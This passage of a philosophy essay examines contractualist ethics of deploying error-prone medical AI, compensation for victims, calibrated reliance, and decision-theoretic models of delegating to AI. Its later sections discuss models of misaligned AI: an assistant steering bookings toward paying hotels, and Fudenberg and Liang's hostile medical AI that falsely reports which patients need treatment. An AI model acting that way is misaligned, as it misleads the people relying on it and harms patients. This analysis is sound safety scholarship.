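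Other versions of the ex ante view protect the group less. *Intertwined Fates and Why Ex-Ante Contractualism Cannot Handle Them* (Ossenkopp 2026) describes one that minimises the sum of all complaints strong enough to be relevant, and Frick defends a variant of it. If both sides' complaints are strong enough, the total is 200 expected errors against the switch and 4,200 against keeping the doctors, so the group loses. It also loses if we compare one member with one patient outside the group. But the group can still reject using the system for everyone in favour of the divided arrangement, in which doctors judge only the group's cases, provided that the burden on each patient outside the group is small.

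### Why prospects might be what matters

The two methods give different answers when many people gain a little and a few suffer badly. A second hypothetical program, the quick system, makes all the doctors' mistakes and also misjudges ten more of the 100,000 patients. Its advantage is that patients get an answer the same day rather than after an anxious week.

Each patient would take on an extra 1 in 10,000 risk of getting the wrong treatment to avoid a week's wait, and many people would think this reasonable. But ten people would get the wrong treatment so that others could have an answer sooner. If we judge by the harm that results, each of the ten has a far stronger complaint than anyone who has to wait, so the hospital must not use the quick system.

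Frick (2015), in *Contractualism and social risk*, defends the ex ante view with an argument that Steuwer (2021), in *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk*, reconstructs roughly as follows:

1. If a risk affected only one person and was in her interest, it would be permissible to impose it on her.
2. A second person in the same position would not change this, because the two do not compete for anything.
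3. The same is true of each further person, however many there are.
4. So it is permissible to impose the risk on all of them.

If the hospital may use the quick system for one patient, it may use it for 100,000. An ex post contractualist has to say that individually acceptable offers become wrong once the hospital has made enough of them.

Aaron James makes a similar point about ambulances, which may ignore ordinary traffic rules even though this puts other people at risk. We can justify this to each person by pointing out that she may need an ambulance herself, without counting how many lives the exemption saves. Endörfer replies that the count matters too, because we would surely reconsider the exemption if speeding ambulances killed more people than they saved.

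### Victims whom nobody can name

The ex ante view makes a person's complaint depend on what others know about her. In one of Steuwer's cases, taken from Michael Otsuka, a government must release a hazard over either Florida or California to prevent a much worse disaster. In Florida, a man called Bob Johnson would lose his leg. In California, exactly one of 40 million residents would die, someone with a rare genetic predisposition whom nobody can identify. Since each Californian has only a 1-in-40-million chance of dying, Bob has by far the strongest complaint ex ante. On this view, the government would have to release the hazard over California and let someone die to save Bob's leg.

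Suppose the hospital faces a similar choice. It can afford either a second opinion for one named patient, whom the system is certain to misjudge, or a repair that will stop the system from misjudging ten others, whom nobody can identify. The named patient's complaint is *H*, while everyone else's is *H*/10,000. If the hospital compares complaints one at a time, it must help the named patient and let the system misjudge the other ten.

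Rüger argues in *On Ex Ante Contractualism* (2018) that contractualists should find implications like these very hard to accept. He calls Frick's argument for giving identified lives priority over unidentified ones unsound, and recommends an amended ex post approach. Suikkanen also objects in *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism* that ex ante views give moral weight to irrelevant information about who people are.

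On the ex ante view, no patient had a complaint about the switch before the audit, but 10,000 did after it, although neither the software nor the patients had changed. This gives a hospital that wants to avoid complaints a practical reason not to audit. An ex ante contractualist can reply that patients could reasonably reject any principle that lets hospitals skip a cheap audit. That seems right, but it doesn't help the victims of errors that no affordable audit would find.

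The ex ante view also seems to allow a lottery that selects a few people for painful medical experiments, as long as everyone's prospects improve when the lottery is announced. Frick rules this out with a Decomposition Test, which requires each separate act to be justifiable to each person. When the experiments begin, the people selected face certain harm and can object. The test does not help the ten unidentified patients, because the hospital never harms them knowing who they are.

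### Why results might be what matters

Sophia Reibetanz, whom Endörfer quotes, defends the ex post view. She argues that if we know a principle will harm someone, we should give that person a complaint based on the full size of the harm, even if we can't yet say who it is. According to Morgan-Knapp, Scanlon originally framed contractualism this way, though he later allowed that this might have been a mistake.

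Critics object that the ex post view would forbid too much. Sooner or later, debris from an aeroplane will badly injure someone who never flies, and that injury is worse than what any passenger would lose if there were no flights. Elizabeth Ashford and others conclude that the view would ban air travel and much of ordinary life. Endörfer thinks this is exaggerated, since the view gives people undiscounted complaints only about foreseeable harms. A harm is foreseeable, in his sense, when the chance that at least one person will suffer it is close to 1. He treats this as equivalent to each of *n* people running a risk of about 1 in *n*, but if 100,000 people independently run a risk of 1 in 100,000, the chance that at least one of them suffers the harm is only about 63 per cent.

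Any threshold makes the verdict depend on how many people a decision covers. Steuwer shows this with the counties of California, and the hospital network can illustrate it too. Suppose the network has 1,000 clinics with 100 patients each. If one clinic adopts the quick system, there is about a 1 per cent chance of even one extra wrong answer, so the clinic may discount the harm and go ahead. All 1,000 clinics could reason this way. But if the head office makes the same decision for all of them, it can foresee about ten extra errors, so the decision is wrong. Every patient runs the same risk in both cases, so it is hard to identify any patient whom the head office wrongs but the clinics don't.

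Ex post contractualism also has difficulty with errors that cluster. Suppose the quick system's extra mistakes could come only from a fault that had a 1-in-10,000 chance of occurring and would make it misjudge all 100,000 patients. The expected number of errors would still be ten, but nobody could foresee that even one patient would suffer. The ex post contractualist would then discount every complaint to *H*/10,000 and might have to allow the system. Steuwer makes this point with a gas that will almost certainly do nothing but might kill everyone in California. An ex post contractualist could forbid such risks by adding up the small complaints, but would then have to explain why the football fans can't add up theirs against Jones.

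Ex post contractualists can reply to the argument from the single person by distinguishing a wrong act from a wrong decision. If a doctor uses the quick system for one patient and it misjudges her, she could reasonably reject the act, but the decision to run so small a risk may still have been reasonable. A hospital deciding for 100,000 patients knows in advance that about ten of its acts will turn out to be wrong in this way, which is a reason not to use the system for all of them. On this account, a careful driver who kills a child has acted wrongly, even though she decided well. Some people will accept this description of her, and others will think she was only terribly unlucky.

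Suikkanen combines the approaches by keeping the ex post view but counting the risks people have to live under as well as the harms they suffer. Lenman (2008), in *Contractualism and risk imposition*, looks beyond them and suggests an Aim Consistency Principle, which gives moral weight to the aims an act is consistent with, whatever the agent actually intends. A hospital could test and monitor the system in a way that is consistent with trying to judge every patient correctly, whether it deploys the system to save money or to help patients. It would be harder to say this of a hospital that read the audit and then used the system on the group anyway. The principle offers an attractive explanation of why precautions matter, but it doesn't specify how many unavoidable errors are too many.

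### Errors that are already fixed

Steuwer thinks the usual debate overlooks a difference between two kinds of probability. Before someone tosses a fair coin, the chance of heads is 50 per cent. Once it has landed and she has covered it with her hand, we might still say 50 per cent, but only because we don't know the result. Steuwer calls the first an objective risk and the second an epistemic one. On his view, objective ex ante contractualism, we should discount complaints only by objective risk.

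In the Bob Johnson case, one Californian already has the genetic predisposition. Her objective chance of death is 100 per cent, so she has a complaint of full strength and the government should release the hazard over Florida. Steuwer contrasts this with a roulette wheel that would pick one Californian at random to die. Nobody's fate is settled before the wheel spins, so each Californian has only a tiny complaint and Bob's is stronger. Steuwer accepts this result even if the wheel would kill ten people. He says the person with the predisposition is doomed, while the roulette victim is only luckless, since she could have survived.

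The distinction matters for AI because a program's mistakes may be settled before anyone uses it. Suppose the hospital's software always gives the same output for the same record, and the 100,000 patients' records are already on file. The 1,000 patients whom it will misjudge are then like the Californian with the predisposition, and the 1 per cent risk assigned to each patient reflects only what the hospital knows. If the software's answers were partly random, or if the patients had not yet fallen ill, those it misjudged would be more like the roulette victims.

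Whether the hospital should switch to the system depends on why its doctors make mistakes. Suppose their errors depend on chance factors, such as who is on duty and how tired they are. The error table implies that doctors misjudge 80 per cent of the 1,000 patients whom the system fails and about 4.2 per cent of the other 99,000. Assume for simplicity that patients within each group face the same risk. Switching then raises the chance of an error by 20 percentage points for each of the 1,000 and lowers it by about 4.2 points for each of the rest. If we compare individual patients' complaints one at a time, the strongest are against switching, so the hospital should keep its doctors even though they make 4,000 more errors.

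Steuwer could avoid this result, because he allows people to combine their complaints when these are close enough in strength to the opposing complaints. He suggests that a 50 per cent chance of death is close enough to certain death. It is unclear whether 4.2 points is close enough to 20, but if it is, the hospital should switch. If the doctors' errors are also fixed in advance, for instance because certain records would mislead any oncologist, this question does not arise, because the doctors then doom 4,200 patients whom the system would judge correctly, while the system dooms 200 whom the doctors would judge correctly.

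On this view, a lot depends on whether oncologists make mistakes because they are tired or because the records are misleading. That may seem odd, but Steuwer accepts a similar conclusion about vaccines, where he thinks it matters whether a rare fatal reaction comes from a random mutation or from a genetic predisposition. He supports this with a story about an Allied air base in the Second World War, though the man who told it could not vouch for its truth. Only one in four pilots survived their missions. If half the planes had carried more bombs and too little fuel to return, the other half could have stayed behind, and twice as many pilots would have lived. Nobody adopted the plan, and Steuwer thinks this was because it meant sending some men to certain death.

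The story supports the claim that there is a reason not to doom people, but it may be persuasive partly because commanders order men to fly to their deaths. In the hospital case, by contrast, nobody would know the 1,000 patients' fate, including the patients themselves. Steuwer's view still has an advantage over the standard ex ante view. On Steuwer's view, patients whom the software is bound to misjudge have the same complaint whether or not anyone has done an audit, so the hospital cannot weaken their complaints by avoiding one.

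### Patients who feel differently about risk

Calculations of expected burden count a 1-in-10,000 chance of *H* the same as a certain loss of *H*/10,000. Many people are more cautious than that. A patient might refuse the quick system because she would rather wait a week than run any avoidable risk of the wrong treatment, while her neighbour would gladly take the risk.

As Endörfer explains, contractualists consider the reasons that people in a certain position normally have, rather than the opinions of actual individuals. They therefore cannot settle this by asking each patient what she thinks. They would have to decide how cautious a reasonable patient is, and several answers seem defensible. If the hospital can offer both services, it would be better to let each patient choose.

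Attitudes to risk matter less for the original switch. A 1 per cent chance of an error is better than a 5 per cent chance of the same error, however cautious someone is. But a patient might trust the doctors' well-documented 5 per cent more than the system's estimated 1 per cent. She could reasonably prefer a risk she understands to one that is probably smaller, which is another reason to give her a choice.

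### What the hospital owes the 200

Suppose the hospital permissibly switches to the system, which then misjudges 200 patients whom a doctor would have judged correctly. It would be strange to tell these patients that nobody owes them anything because their prospects were excellent, but Endörfer argues that the ex ante view implies roughly this.

His example, borrowed from Rahul Kumar, is Jeb, an Amish farmer who never flies but loses an arm when debris from an aeroplane hits him in his field. Ten million people live under flight paths and face the same one-in-a-million risk. Suppose that $500,000 would fully compensate for an injury like Jeb's. The airlines could pay $500,000 to each person whom debris injures, or they could pay everyone at risk 50 cents in advance and nothing afterwards. Both schemes have an expected value of 50 cents per person, so ex ante, nobody who is neutral about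 risk has a reason to prefer one to the other. If the advance payment were a dollar, everyone would have reason to prefer it. But it seems callous to tell a man who has lost his arm that the dollar he already received was his compensation.

Kumar suggests, about a similar case, that people would still have a general duty to help. Endörfer replies that if this duty requires only emergency care, Jeb is still much worse off than he needs to be. If it is generous enough to replace the $500,000, then the ex post view can also permit air travel, because victims will get enough help to meet their complaints. The ex ante view would then lose its main advantage, that it forbids less.

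Another reply is that people are cautious and would insist on the larger payment after an injury. Endörfer answers that a high enough advance payment, such as $10,000, would still persuade them. Paying that to ten million people would cost $100 billion, compared with $5 million for the ten expected victims. He says that contractualists may consider only what each contributor pays, not the total. But even if 100 million passengers shared the cost, each would have to pay $1,000 instead of five cents, and they could reasonably object. His argument works better if a few dollars would persuade people, which might be true for such a small risk.

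A defender of the ex ante view could also say that Jeb could have spent his 50 cents on insurance. If insurers offered $500,000 of cover at that price and he knowingly turned it down, it is less obvious that the airlines owe him full compensation for his arm. But few people can buy insurance against a hospital's misjudgements at a fair price, especially if they already have cancer.

On the ex post view, compensation is due to people who actually suffer harm. Endörfer uses Robert Nozick's definition, on which full compensation leaves a person no worse off than she would otherwise have been. By that standard, the hospital owes compensation to the 200 but not to the other 800, whom the doctors would have misjudged too. Since the hospital would struggle to tell them apart, it might pay each of the 1,000 a fifth of the full amount, which would cost the same as paying the 200 in full. But each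 of the 200 would then receive only a fifth of what she had lost, on the grounds that she was probably not among those harmed. This looks like the callous treatment of Jeb on a smaller scale. Paying all 1,000 in full would avoid this but cost five times as much.

### Harm that is nobody's fault

Patients who want compensation often have to show that somebody was at fault. Strange errors make this difficult, because engineers are not at fault for failing to predict what nobody could have. Responsibility is also spread across organisations. One company may build a general model, a second group may adapt it for medicine, and a hospital may then use it.

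If compensation depended on finding a culprit, patients might receive nothing for the least predictable errors. So there is a good case for schemes that pay patients without first establishing blame, alongside efforts to hold careless or dishonest people to account. Contractualism can help justify these schemes. On Kumar's view, people like Jeb have a claim to compensation even if the airlines did not wrong them, because the claim is part of what makes the practice acceptable to those who bear its risks.

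The hospital is in a similar position. It may not have been able to foresee that its system would misjudge a particular patient with a simple tumour, but it knew from its own error table to expect about 200 victims. It chose the policy anyway, for the sake of the patients who would gain, and that seems enough to make it responsible for the harm even if no one deserves blame. No-fault payments could make hospitals and developers less careful, which is a reason to keep investigating errors and to charge more to those who cause many of them.

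### Whether compensation can justify deployment

On the ex ante view, a promise of compensation can make an otherwise objectionable deployment permissible, because it improves the prospects of people who would otherwise lose. If members of the minority group object to a 2-point increase in their chance of an error, the hospital could offer them enough money to outweigh it. Failing to offer compensation could also make the deployment wrong. Endörfer reports Yunmeng Cai's argument that people can reasonably reject a risky practice if a less risky one would bring a similar benefit, and compensation reduces what the people at risk stand to lose.

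On the ex post view, compensation can justify deployment only if it repairs the harm well enough that the victims no longer have the strongest complaint. It might do so for someone who loses six months' wages because of unnecessary chemotherapy. The payment must also be certain, so a promise from a start-up that may soon be bankrupt is worth little unless the company buys insurance or puts money aside. If compensation is extremely expensive, the people who have to pay for it may also have a strong complaint.

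On either view, some acts remain wrong no matter how much the victim is paid. Endörfer imagines someone who loads five rounds into a six-chambered gun, aims it at a stranger's legs, pulls the trigger, and pays in full for any injury. The stranger can reject a principle that permits this because of how it treats her, apart from any harm it does her. People can object to discrimination in the same way. If the hospital gives a minority worse care and pays them to accept it, they might reasonably object that they wanted a doctor rather than the money.

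A patient who dies cannot be compensated. The ex post case for deploying the original system therefore rests on the 4,200 patients it spares comparable harm, and paying the families of those who die only fulfils a duty that arises afterwards. The quick system spares people at most a week's wait. If even one of its ten extra errors is likely to be fatal, the hospital would owe the patient's family compensation, but on the ex post view, promising to pay would not make using the system permissible.

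## When is it reasonable to rely on a system one does not trust?

Once the hospital has deployed its system, an oncologist still has to decide what to do with each output. She may not trust the system in any sense philosophers have proposed, but she can rely on it, as she relies on a thermometer. Her reliance is calibrated if she relies on the system only as far as its known performance on the task justifies. This is hard because she can't tell from a good overall record whether the system is right about the patient in front of her.

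### Reliability in place of trust

Dorsch and Deroy (2024), in *Quasi-Metacognitive Machines*, argue that people who calibrate their reliance on AI do not need it to be morally trustworthy. Suppose a woman asks her partner to cut her hair, although he has never cut anyone's. She has no evidence of his skill, but she knows that he is a good person and will take care because he respects her feelings. Her trust makes up for what she does not know about his ability. Dorsch and Deroy think trust is not needed for this purpose when developers have tested an AI system on many cases with known answers, because people can look up how well it performs.

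Their main example is the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which child welfare staff use when someone reports that a child is being mistreated. The tool combines hundreds of pieces of data into a score that predicts how likely child welfare services are to become involved with the family in the long term. A high enough score makes an investigation mandatory. Otherwise a staff member, the screener, decides whether to investigate. Ideally, she would follow the score when it is right and depart from it when it is wrong.

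Dorsch and Deroy ask whether moral trustworthiness would help the screener tell accurate scores from inaccurate ones. Replacing the tool with a morally perfect person would not help her, because a person can be good without knowing which facts predict abuse. Giving the tool emotions would not help much either. If she learned that the tool gave a score of 15 out of 20 because it felt fear rather than sadness, she would still have to find out what had caused the fear.

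They propose giving her a second number that expresses how reliable the first one is. A score of 18 with 80 per cent confidence deserves more weight than the same score with 20 per cent. A tool without a moral sense could provide this number, and could also show which facts raised the score, such as a parent's recent drug charges, and how far its confidence would fall without them.

The argument is persuasive about what a screener needs, but it runs together two kinds of number. A confidence score belongs to a single prediction. The F1 score, which Dorsch and Deroy treat as a measure of confidence, describes a system's performance over a whole set of test cases:

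F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of flagged cases that the tool was right to flag, and recall is the share of real cases that it flags. The tool's F1 score, which combines the two, is the same for every family, so a screener cannot use it to decide which predictions to doubt.

It can also hide the kind of mistake a tool makes. Suppose that children are in danger in 160 of the families that people report in a year, and compare two tools:

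| | Families flagged | Rightly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Real cases missed | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First tool | 100 | 80 | 20 | 80 | 0.62 |
| Second tool | 256 | 128 | 128 | 32 | 0.62 |

The second tool finds 48 more children in danger but sends investigators to 108 more innocent families. Someone who sees only the F1 scores would think the tools were equally good. Calibration therefore depends on somebody choosing the right figures to publish, and the people who rely on those figures may be unable to tell whether they are the right ones.

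### What the scores leave out

Published scores describe how a system performed on the cases used to test it, and the next case may be different. The test data may be old, include few people from some group, or contain no records altered to fool the system. Suppose a hospital's system has an overall error rate of 1 per cent but errs much more often for patients from a minority group. Those patients would rely on it far too much if they went by the overall rate. Separate figures for each group would help, but no set of figures can cover every way a new patient may differ from earlier ones.

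Dorsch and Deroy limit their argument to systems that learn from data with known correct answers, which leaves out many uses of general-purpose chatbots. Someone might ask the same chatbot to explain a rash, draft a contract and plan a diet. Its results on a standard medical exam are weak evidence of whether its explanation of that person's rash is correct. Researchers can test it on rashes, but much of its appeal is that it can also do tasks nobody has tested it on.

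In a footnote, Dorsch and Deroy reply that deploying AI in novel situations without the required training would be unethical and bad engineering. This is good advice for a child welfare agency but less useful for chatbots, because people will keep asking them new questions and often don't know beforehand how much depends on the answer.

This difficulty may grow, because Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, expect AI systems to gather, check and produce knowledge with little human input, sometimes by drawing on other AI systems. Nobody can master every subject, so people already depend on experts whose work they cannot check, and they may come to depend on AI in the same way. Marchal and colleagues therefore want to build trustworthy AI, by which they mean AI that is demonstrably competent, that behaves with epistemic virtue, and whose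 false claims others can show to be false. They disagree with Dorsch and Deroy less than the word "trustworthy" suggests, since people can test a machine's competence and openness to correction without assuming that it has morals.

Marchal and colleagues also warn that people may lose skills as they come to depend on AI. This would undermine calibration, because a screener who no longer practises judging cases herself has little to compare the tool's score with.

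A morally trustworthy AI system, one that was sensitive to moral norms, would give its users some assurance about how it would behave in situations nobody had tested. Dorsch and Deroy therefore go too far in calling moral trustworthiness unnecessary. But users would need good evidence that a system had this sensitivity, and no current system clearly has it. In the meantime, they have to depend on the engineers and regulators who choose the tests. They can also rely on AI less where mistakes would be hard to notice or undo.

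### Whether people use the scores well

Publishing reliability scores helps only if people act on them sensibly. Dorsch and Deroy cite two experiments as evidence that people do. They report that in one of these, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy's *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (2020), participants calibrated their reliance better when they could see the scores.

The other is by Rechkemmer and Yin (2022), in *When Confidence Meets Accuracy*. Dorsch and Deroy cite it for the finding that scores influence whether people believe an AI system's predictions, as long as the scores match its performance. The detailed results are more mixed. Rechkemmer and Yin measured the effect of the confidence that a model displayed and of the accuracy that they stated for it. An effect size of 0 means that the information made no difference, and 1 would mean that it accounted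 for all the variation in people's responses:

| What they measured | Effect of displayed confidence | Effect of stated accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in the predictions | 0.111 (p < 0.001) | 0.016 (p < 0.001) |
| Agreement with the predictions | 0.003 (p = 0.160) | 0.007 (p = 0.035) |
| Switching to the model's answer | 0.005 (p = 0.080) | 0.008 (p = 0.032) |
| Self-reported trust | 0.000 (p = 0.973) | 0.035 (p < 0.001) |

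The model's displayed confidence clearly affected what people believed, but it had no statistically significant effect (p < 0.05) on whether they agreed with the model or switched to its answer. Its stated accuracy affected both slightly. A screener's beliefs about a score matter to a family only if they change what the screener does, so this is weaker support than Dorsch and Deroy need.

It seems to help if a model's confidence tracks its accuracy. In *Trustworthiness Perceptions of Machine Learning Algorithms*, 130 people recruited online monitored a model that sorted images. One version was highly confident even when it was wrong, while the other's confidence was closer to its accuracy. People performed better with the second version.

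A more recent experiment, reported in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), is less encouraging. Participants answered questions on their own, then saw an AI system's answer, and then saw an explanation of it. The researchers told them that the AI had been right about 76 per cent of the time. Seeing its answers improved their accuracy substantially, but only to 49.8 per cent. If the questions were typical, anyone who copied the AI would have scored about 76 per cent. The explanations didn't improve accuracy further, leaving it at 48.8 per cent, though participants' confidence rose during the experiment.

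Participants were also less likely to adopt a conflicting answer from the AI when they were confident in their own. Each extra point of confidence lowered the odds by about 42 per cent. That would have been sensible if their confidence had reliably indicated whether they were right, but the final scores suggest that many of them kept wrong answers. The reported statistics imply that only about 27 people took part, so the exact percentages deserve little weight. Still, the gap between 50 and 76 per cent is large, and it arose because people relied on the AI too little, although they knew its record. Dorsch and Deroy say in their subtitle that "communicating reliability is enough", but it was not enough for these participants.

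Good calibration also improves accuracy less when people and machines tend to misjudge the same cases. Suppose the hospital's system could mark 2,000 of the 100,000 patients as uncertain, including all 1,000 whom it misjudges, and the hospital sent all 2,000 to a doctor. The doctors also misjudge 800 of those 1,000, and at their usual rate for patients whom the system gets right, they would misjudge about 42 of the other 1,000. The hospital would still make about 842 mistakes, down from 1,000. That improvement is worthwhile, but its size depends almost entirely on what the doctor knows that the system doesn't.

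### Good and bad reasons for relying

People can rely on a good system for bad reasons. A patient might accept the hospital system's judgement because its app is pleasant to use. The judgement will probably be right, but she could have accepted a dangerous system's judgement for the same reason. People can also doubt a system for bad reasons, such as the nationality of the company's founder. A member of the minority group who has heard about the audit, however, has good reason to question the system.

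Doubting one output differs from doubting the whole system. If the system recommends something that clear medical guidelines forbid, a doctor may be right to overrule it for that patient. But she would be wrong to ignore it from then on, because she would lose the benefit of its better record with other patients.

Some of the best reasons for relying on a system, or for being wary of it, come from working with it. *AI, Trust, and Teaming* proposes that professionals in fields such as medicine and warfare should initially treat autonomous and opaque AI systems much as people treat dogs, and think of themselves as handlers rather than users. A handler cannot ask a dog for its reasons, but he can learn what it does well and what distracts it, and he is responsible for where he takes it. The paper argues that this comparison clarifies which people are responsible for what an AI system does, and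 that lists of dos and don'ts are not enough when mistakes can quickly kill someone. The comparison is meant as a starting point, and the long-run hope is that people will come to see these systems as collaborators.

The proposal to treat doctors as handlers suits calibrated reliance, because a handler's confidence rests on experience of how one particular animal behaves. But a dog's behaviour changes little from day to day, whereas a supplier can replace a hospital's software overnight and make the doctor's experience out of date. Experience also helps by teaching people patterns, and strange errors may follow no pattern that a doctor could learn. A handler can hold a dog back, but doctors have little chance to restrain a system if their hospital gives them five minutes per patient and discourages them from overruling it. In that case, calling them handlers mainly lets the hospital blame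 them for the system's errors.

### A rule for delegating

A doctor who sees each of an AI system's outputs can reject any of them, but someone who lets the system decide gives up that chance. A traveller who lets an AI assistant book and pay for her holiday, for instance, has to decide whether to rely on it before she knows what it will do.

Suppose the assistant is aligned with her interests with probability *q*. If it is, delegating gains her *b*. If it is not, delegating costs her *h*. Booking the holiday herself counts as zero. The expected value of delegating is

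*qb* − (1 − *q*)*h*,

which is positive only if

*q* > *h* / (*b* + *h*).

If the possible harm is nine times the benefit (*b* = 1 and *h* = 9), *q* must exceed 0.9. A traveller who is 80 per cent sure of the assistant should book the holiday herself, because the expected value of delegating is 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 9 = −1. At 95 per cent, it is 0.95 − 0.45 = 0.5.

The threshold depends only on the ratio of *h* to *b*, so multiplying both by ten leaves it at 0.9. Limiting what an assistant may do makes delegation easier to justify only if it reduces the harm by a larger proportion than the benefit. If the traveller gives the assistant a card with a low spending limit, it might still save her as much time but cost her no more than 1 when it goes wrong. The threshold would then be at most 0.5, and she could reasonably use an assistant she thought only 60 per cent likely to be aligned.

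Estimating *q* is the difficult part. Reliability scores mostly measure how often a system makes mistakes, not how likely it is to pursue the wrong ends. An assistant that favours hotels that pay for placement could still score perfectly on a test of whether it books the right dates.

### Delegating some decisions and delegating all of them

*A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) allows for degrees of alignment, whereas the simple rule treats a system as either aligned or not. In its model, a principal, such as a person or a company, considers delegating to an agent, such as an AI system. Each would choose the option with the highest expected value given their own beliefs and values. The principal may be uncertain how accurate the agent's beliefs are, how well its values align with hers, and what its reach is, meaning which options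 and problems it would have access to.

Suppose first that they share the same values. A patient has one of two diseases, and the doctor thinks they are equally likely. The right treatment is worth 1 and the wrong one −1, so if she guesses, her expected payoff is 0. If the patient has the first disease, the system will give it a probability of 0.8, and if he has the second, it will give that one 0.9. In either case the system will choose correctly, so delegating is worth 1. (The numbers come from an abstract example by Herrmann and colleagues.)

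Being willing to delegate every possible decision is much more demanding. A theorem by Dorst and colleagues, which Herrmann and colleagues build on, shows that even with shared values it requires what they call total trust. For any quantity X and any number *t*,

E(X | the agent expects X to be at least *t*) ≥ *t*.

Total trust requires that whenever the principal learns that the agent expects a treatment to add at least five years to someone's life, she expects at least five years too, and likewise for every other quantity. It concerns only the agent's accuracy, not its goodwill.

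If the principal's and the agent's values may differ, Herrmann and colleagues prove that universal delegation also requires near-perfect alignment. If the principal learned exactly what the agent believes and values, she would have to agree with its preferences between any two acts, because delegating everything includes delegating the choices on which they disagree. If she would still prefer surgery for a patient when the agent preferred drugs, she should not let it choose between the two. The proof assumes that the range of possible acts is rich enough to turn any such disagreement into a decision she might face.

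Limited delegation is easier to justify because many disagreements never arise, or make no difference when they do. Herrmann and colleagues illustrate this with a ticket that costs 50p and pays £1 if it rains tomorrow. The principal thinks there is a 50 per cent chance of rain. She also knows that the agent is underconfident: it will put the chance at 60 per cent if it is going to rain and at 40 per cent if it is not. The agent will therefore buy the ticket only when it is going to rain, for an average profit of 25p, whereas she could expect to make nothing by deciding for herself.

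If the ticket costs 90p, the agent would not buy it, but she would want it if she heard that the agent put the chance of rain at 60 per cent, because she would then be certain of rain. Delegating still leaves her no worse off, because she would not have bought the ticket without the agent either. She can therefore delegate bets on rain whatever the ticket's price, although she would not always agree with the agent's choices.

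Reach can also make up for misalignment. In another of their examples, Alice faces one of three boxes, with average payoffs of 2, 0 and −1.67, and can leave it shut. If each box is equally likely, she can expect 0.67. Bob has the same beliefs and values but can also come across two more boxes, worth 2.5 and 5 on average. With all five equally likely, he can expect 1.9. Alice would therefore do better by delegating to Bob even if he kept a fee, as long as it was below about 1.23. Similarly, a traveller might benefit from an assistant that takes a commission if it finds flights she would have missed. Greater reach can also make things worse, for example by allowing an AI system to enter high-stakes negotiations that its user would have stayed out of.

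Herrmann and colleagues compare such cases with a score based on correct and mistaken choices, which does not always agree with the average payoff. In one example, a box is equally likely to contain −$400, $25, $100 or $225. On her own, Alice would leave it shut and get nothing. For a $50 fee, Bob will find out one amount that is not in the box and then decide for her. By this score, Alice should hire him, but his choices earn her about $23 on average, so she loses $27 after the fee. The two measures disagree because the score counts losses that Bob avoids as gains, and his fee makes those losses larger. Someone who cares about the money should compare average payoffs.

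### Consulting a medical system that might be hostile

*Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang 2025) asks how much influence a medical AI system should have if it might be working against its users. In the paper's model, a designer chooses who gets a risky treatment. Treating someone who needs it is worth 1, treating someone who doesn't is worth −1, and not treating is worth 0. The designer knows what fraction *p* of patients need the treatment, but not which ones.

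Suppose 300 of 1,000 patients need treatment, so *p* = 0.3. Treating everybody would be worth 300 − 700 = −400, so without AI the designer should treat nobody. The designer could instead give the AI an extra fact about each patient, such as whether she has a certain heartbeat pattern. Suppose 300 patients have the pattern. The AI reports how many patients with the pattern need treatment, and how many without the pattern do. The designer treats either group if the report implies that at least half of its members need treatment.

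In the best case, the patients with the pattern are exactly those who need treatment, and an aligned AI reports this, so the payoff is 0.3 per patient. In the worst case, none of the patients with the pattern need treatment, but a misaligned AI reports that they all do, so the payoff is −0.3 per patient. Fudenberg and Liang call this pair of worst-case and best-case payoffs, (−0.3, 0.3), the trust point. If the designer gives the AI no extra information, the payoffs are (0, 0), the distrust point.

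A misaligned AI could do more damage by getting the other 700 patients treated. It would have to report that at least 350 of them needed treatment, but the designer knows that only 300 patients do, so the designer would know the report was false. In general, this safeguard works when half of the larger group is more than the total number in need, or (1 − *p*)/2 > *p*, so *p* must be below 1/3. If 400 patients needed treatment and 400 had the pattern, the AI could report that 400 of the 600 without it were in need. Nothing the designer knew would contradict this, and as many as 600 people could get a treatment they didn't need.

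When *p* = 0.3, consulting the AI is worth 0.3*q* − 0.3(1 − *q*), where *q* is the probability that the AI is aligned. This is positive if *q* is above one half, as the simple rule implies when *b* and *h* are equal. The designer could reduce the AI's influence by giving it a fact that singles out only 100 patients, which would cut both the gain in the best case and the loss in the worst case to a third. The threshold would still be one half, so a designer who cares only about expected payoffs has no reason to limit the AI in this way.

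A compromise can be best when *p* is between 1/3 and 2/3. For example, if *p* = 0.4 and there is a 60 per cent chance that the AI is aligned, the trust point is worth 0.6 × 0.4 − 0.4 × 0.6 = 0. Giving the AI a fact that singles out slightly less than a fifth of patients is worth almost 0.6 × 0.2 − 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.04.

Fudenberg and Liang also consider a designer who can choose facts that might prove a patient needs treatment but could never prove that she doesn't. Any patient a misaligned AI picked out would then still have some chance of needing the treatment. With *p* = 0.3, it can be worth consulting an AI with up to about a 71 per cent chance of being misaligned, though the benefit becomes very small. The designer would have to know in advance how much the facts could show.

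These results come from an extreme model, in which the AI either helps or harms as much as possible. A real misaligned system might favour an expensive drug, which would do less damage than trying to pick the worst patients to treat. Fudenberg and Liang leave partial alignment to future work.

### When other people bear the harm

The simple rule assumes that whoever gains *b* also bears *h*. This is roughly true of the traveller, who saves time if her assistant books well and loses money if it books badly. It is not true of the child welfare screener. Relying on the score may help her get through her calls faster, but if the score is wrong, it is a child she leaves in danger or a family put through an undeserved investigation that suffers.

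Suppose a user gains 1 by delegating to a system if it is aligned. If it is misaligned, she loses 1 and bystanders lose 8. Considering only her own interests, she should delegate whenever *q*, the probability that the system is aligned, is above 0.5. At *q* = 0.7, her expected gain is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, while the bystanders' expected loss is 0.3 × 8 = 2.4. Delegating is therefore rational for her, even though it creates an expected net loss of 2 for everyone together.

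She could include the bystanders' losses in *h*, which would raise the threshold to 0.9. But then the rule is the net-benefit test and has the same weakness. At *q* = 0.95, delegating has a total expected value of 0.5. She can expect to gain 0.9, and the bystanders can expect to lose 0.4 and get nothing in return. Whether she may impose that loss on them depends on matters that the rule leaves out, such as whether they benefit from the wider practice, have consented to it or have any power to stop it.

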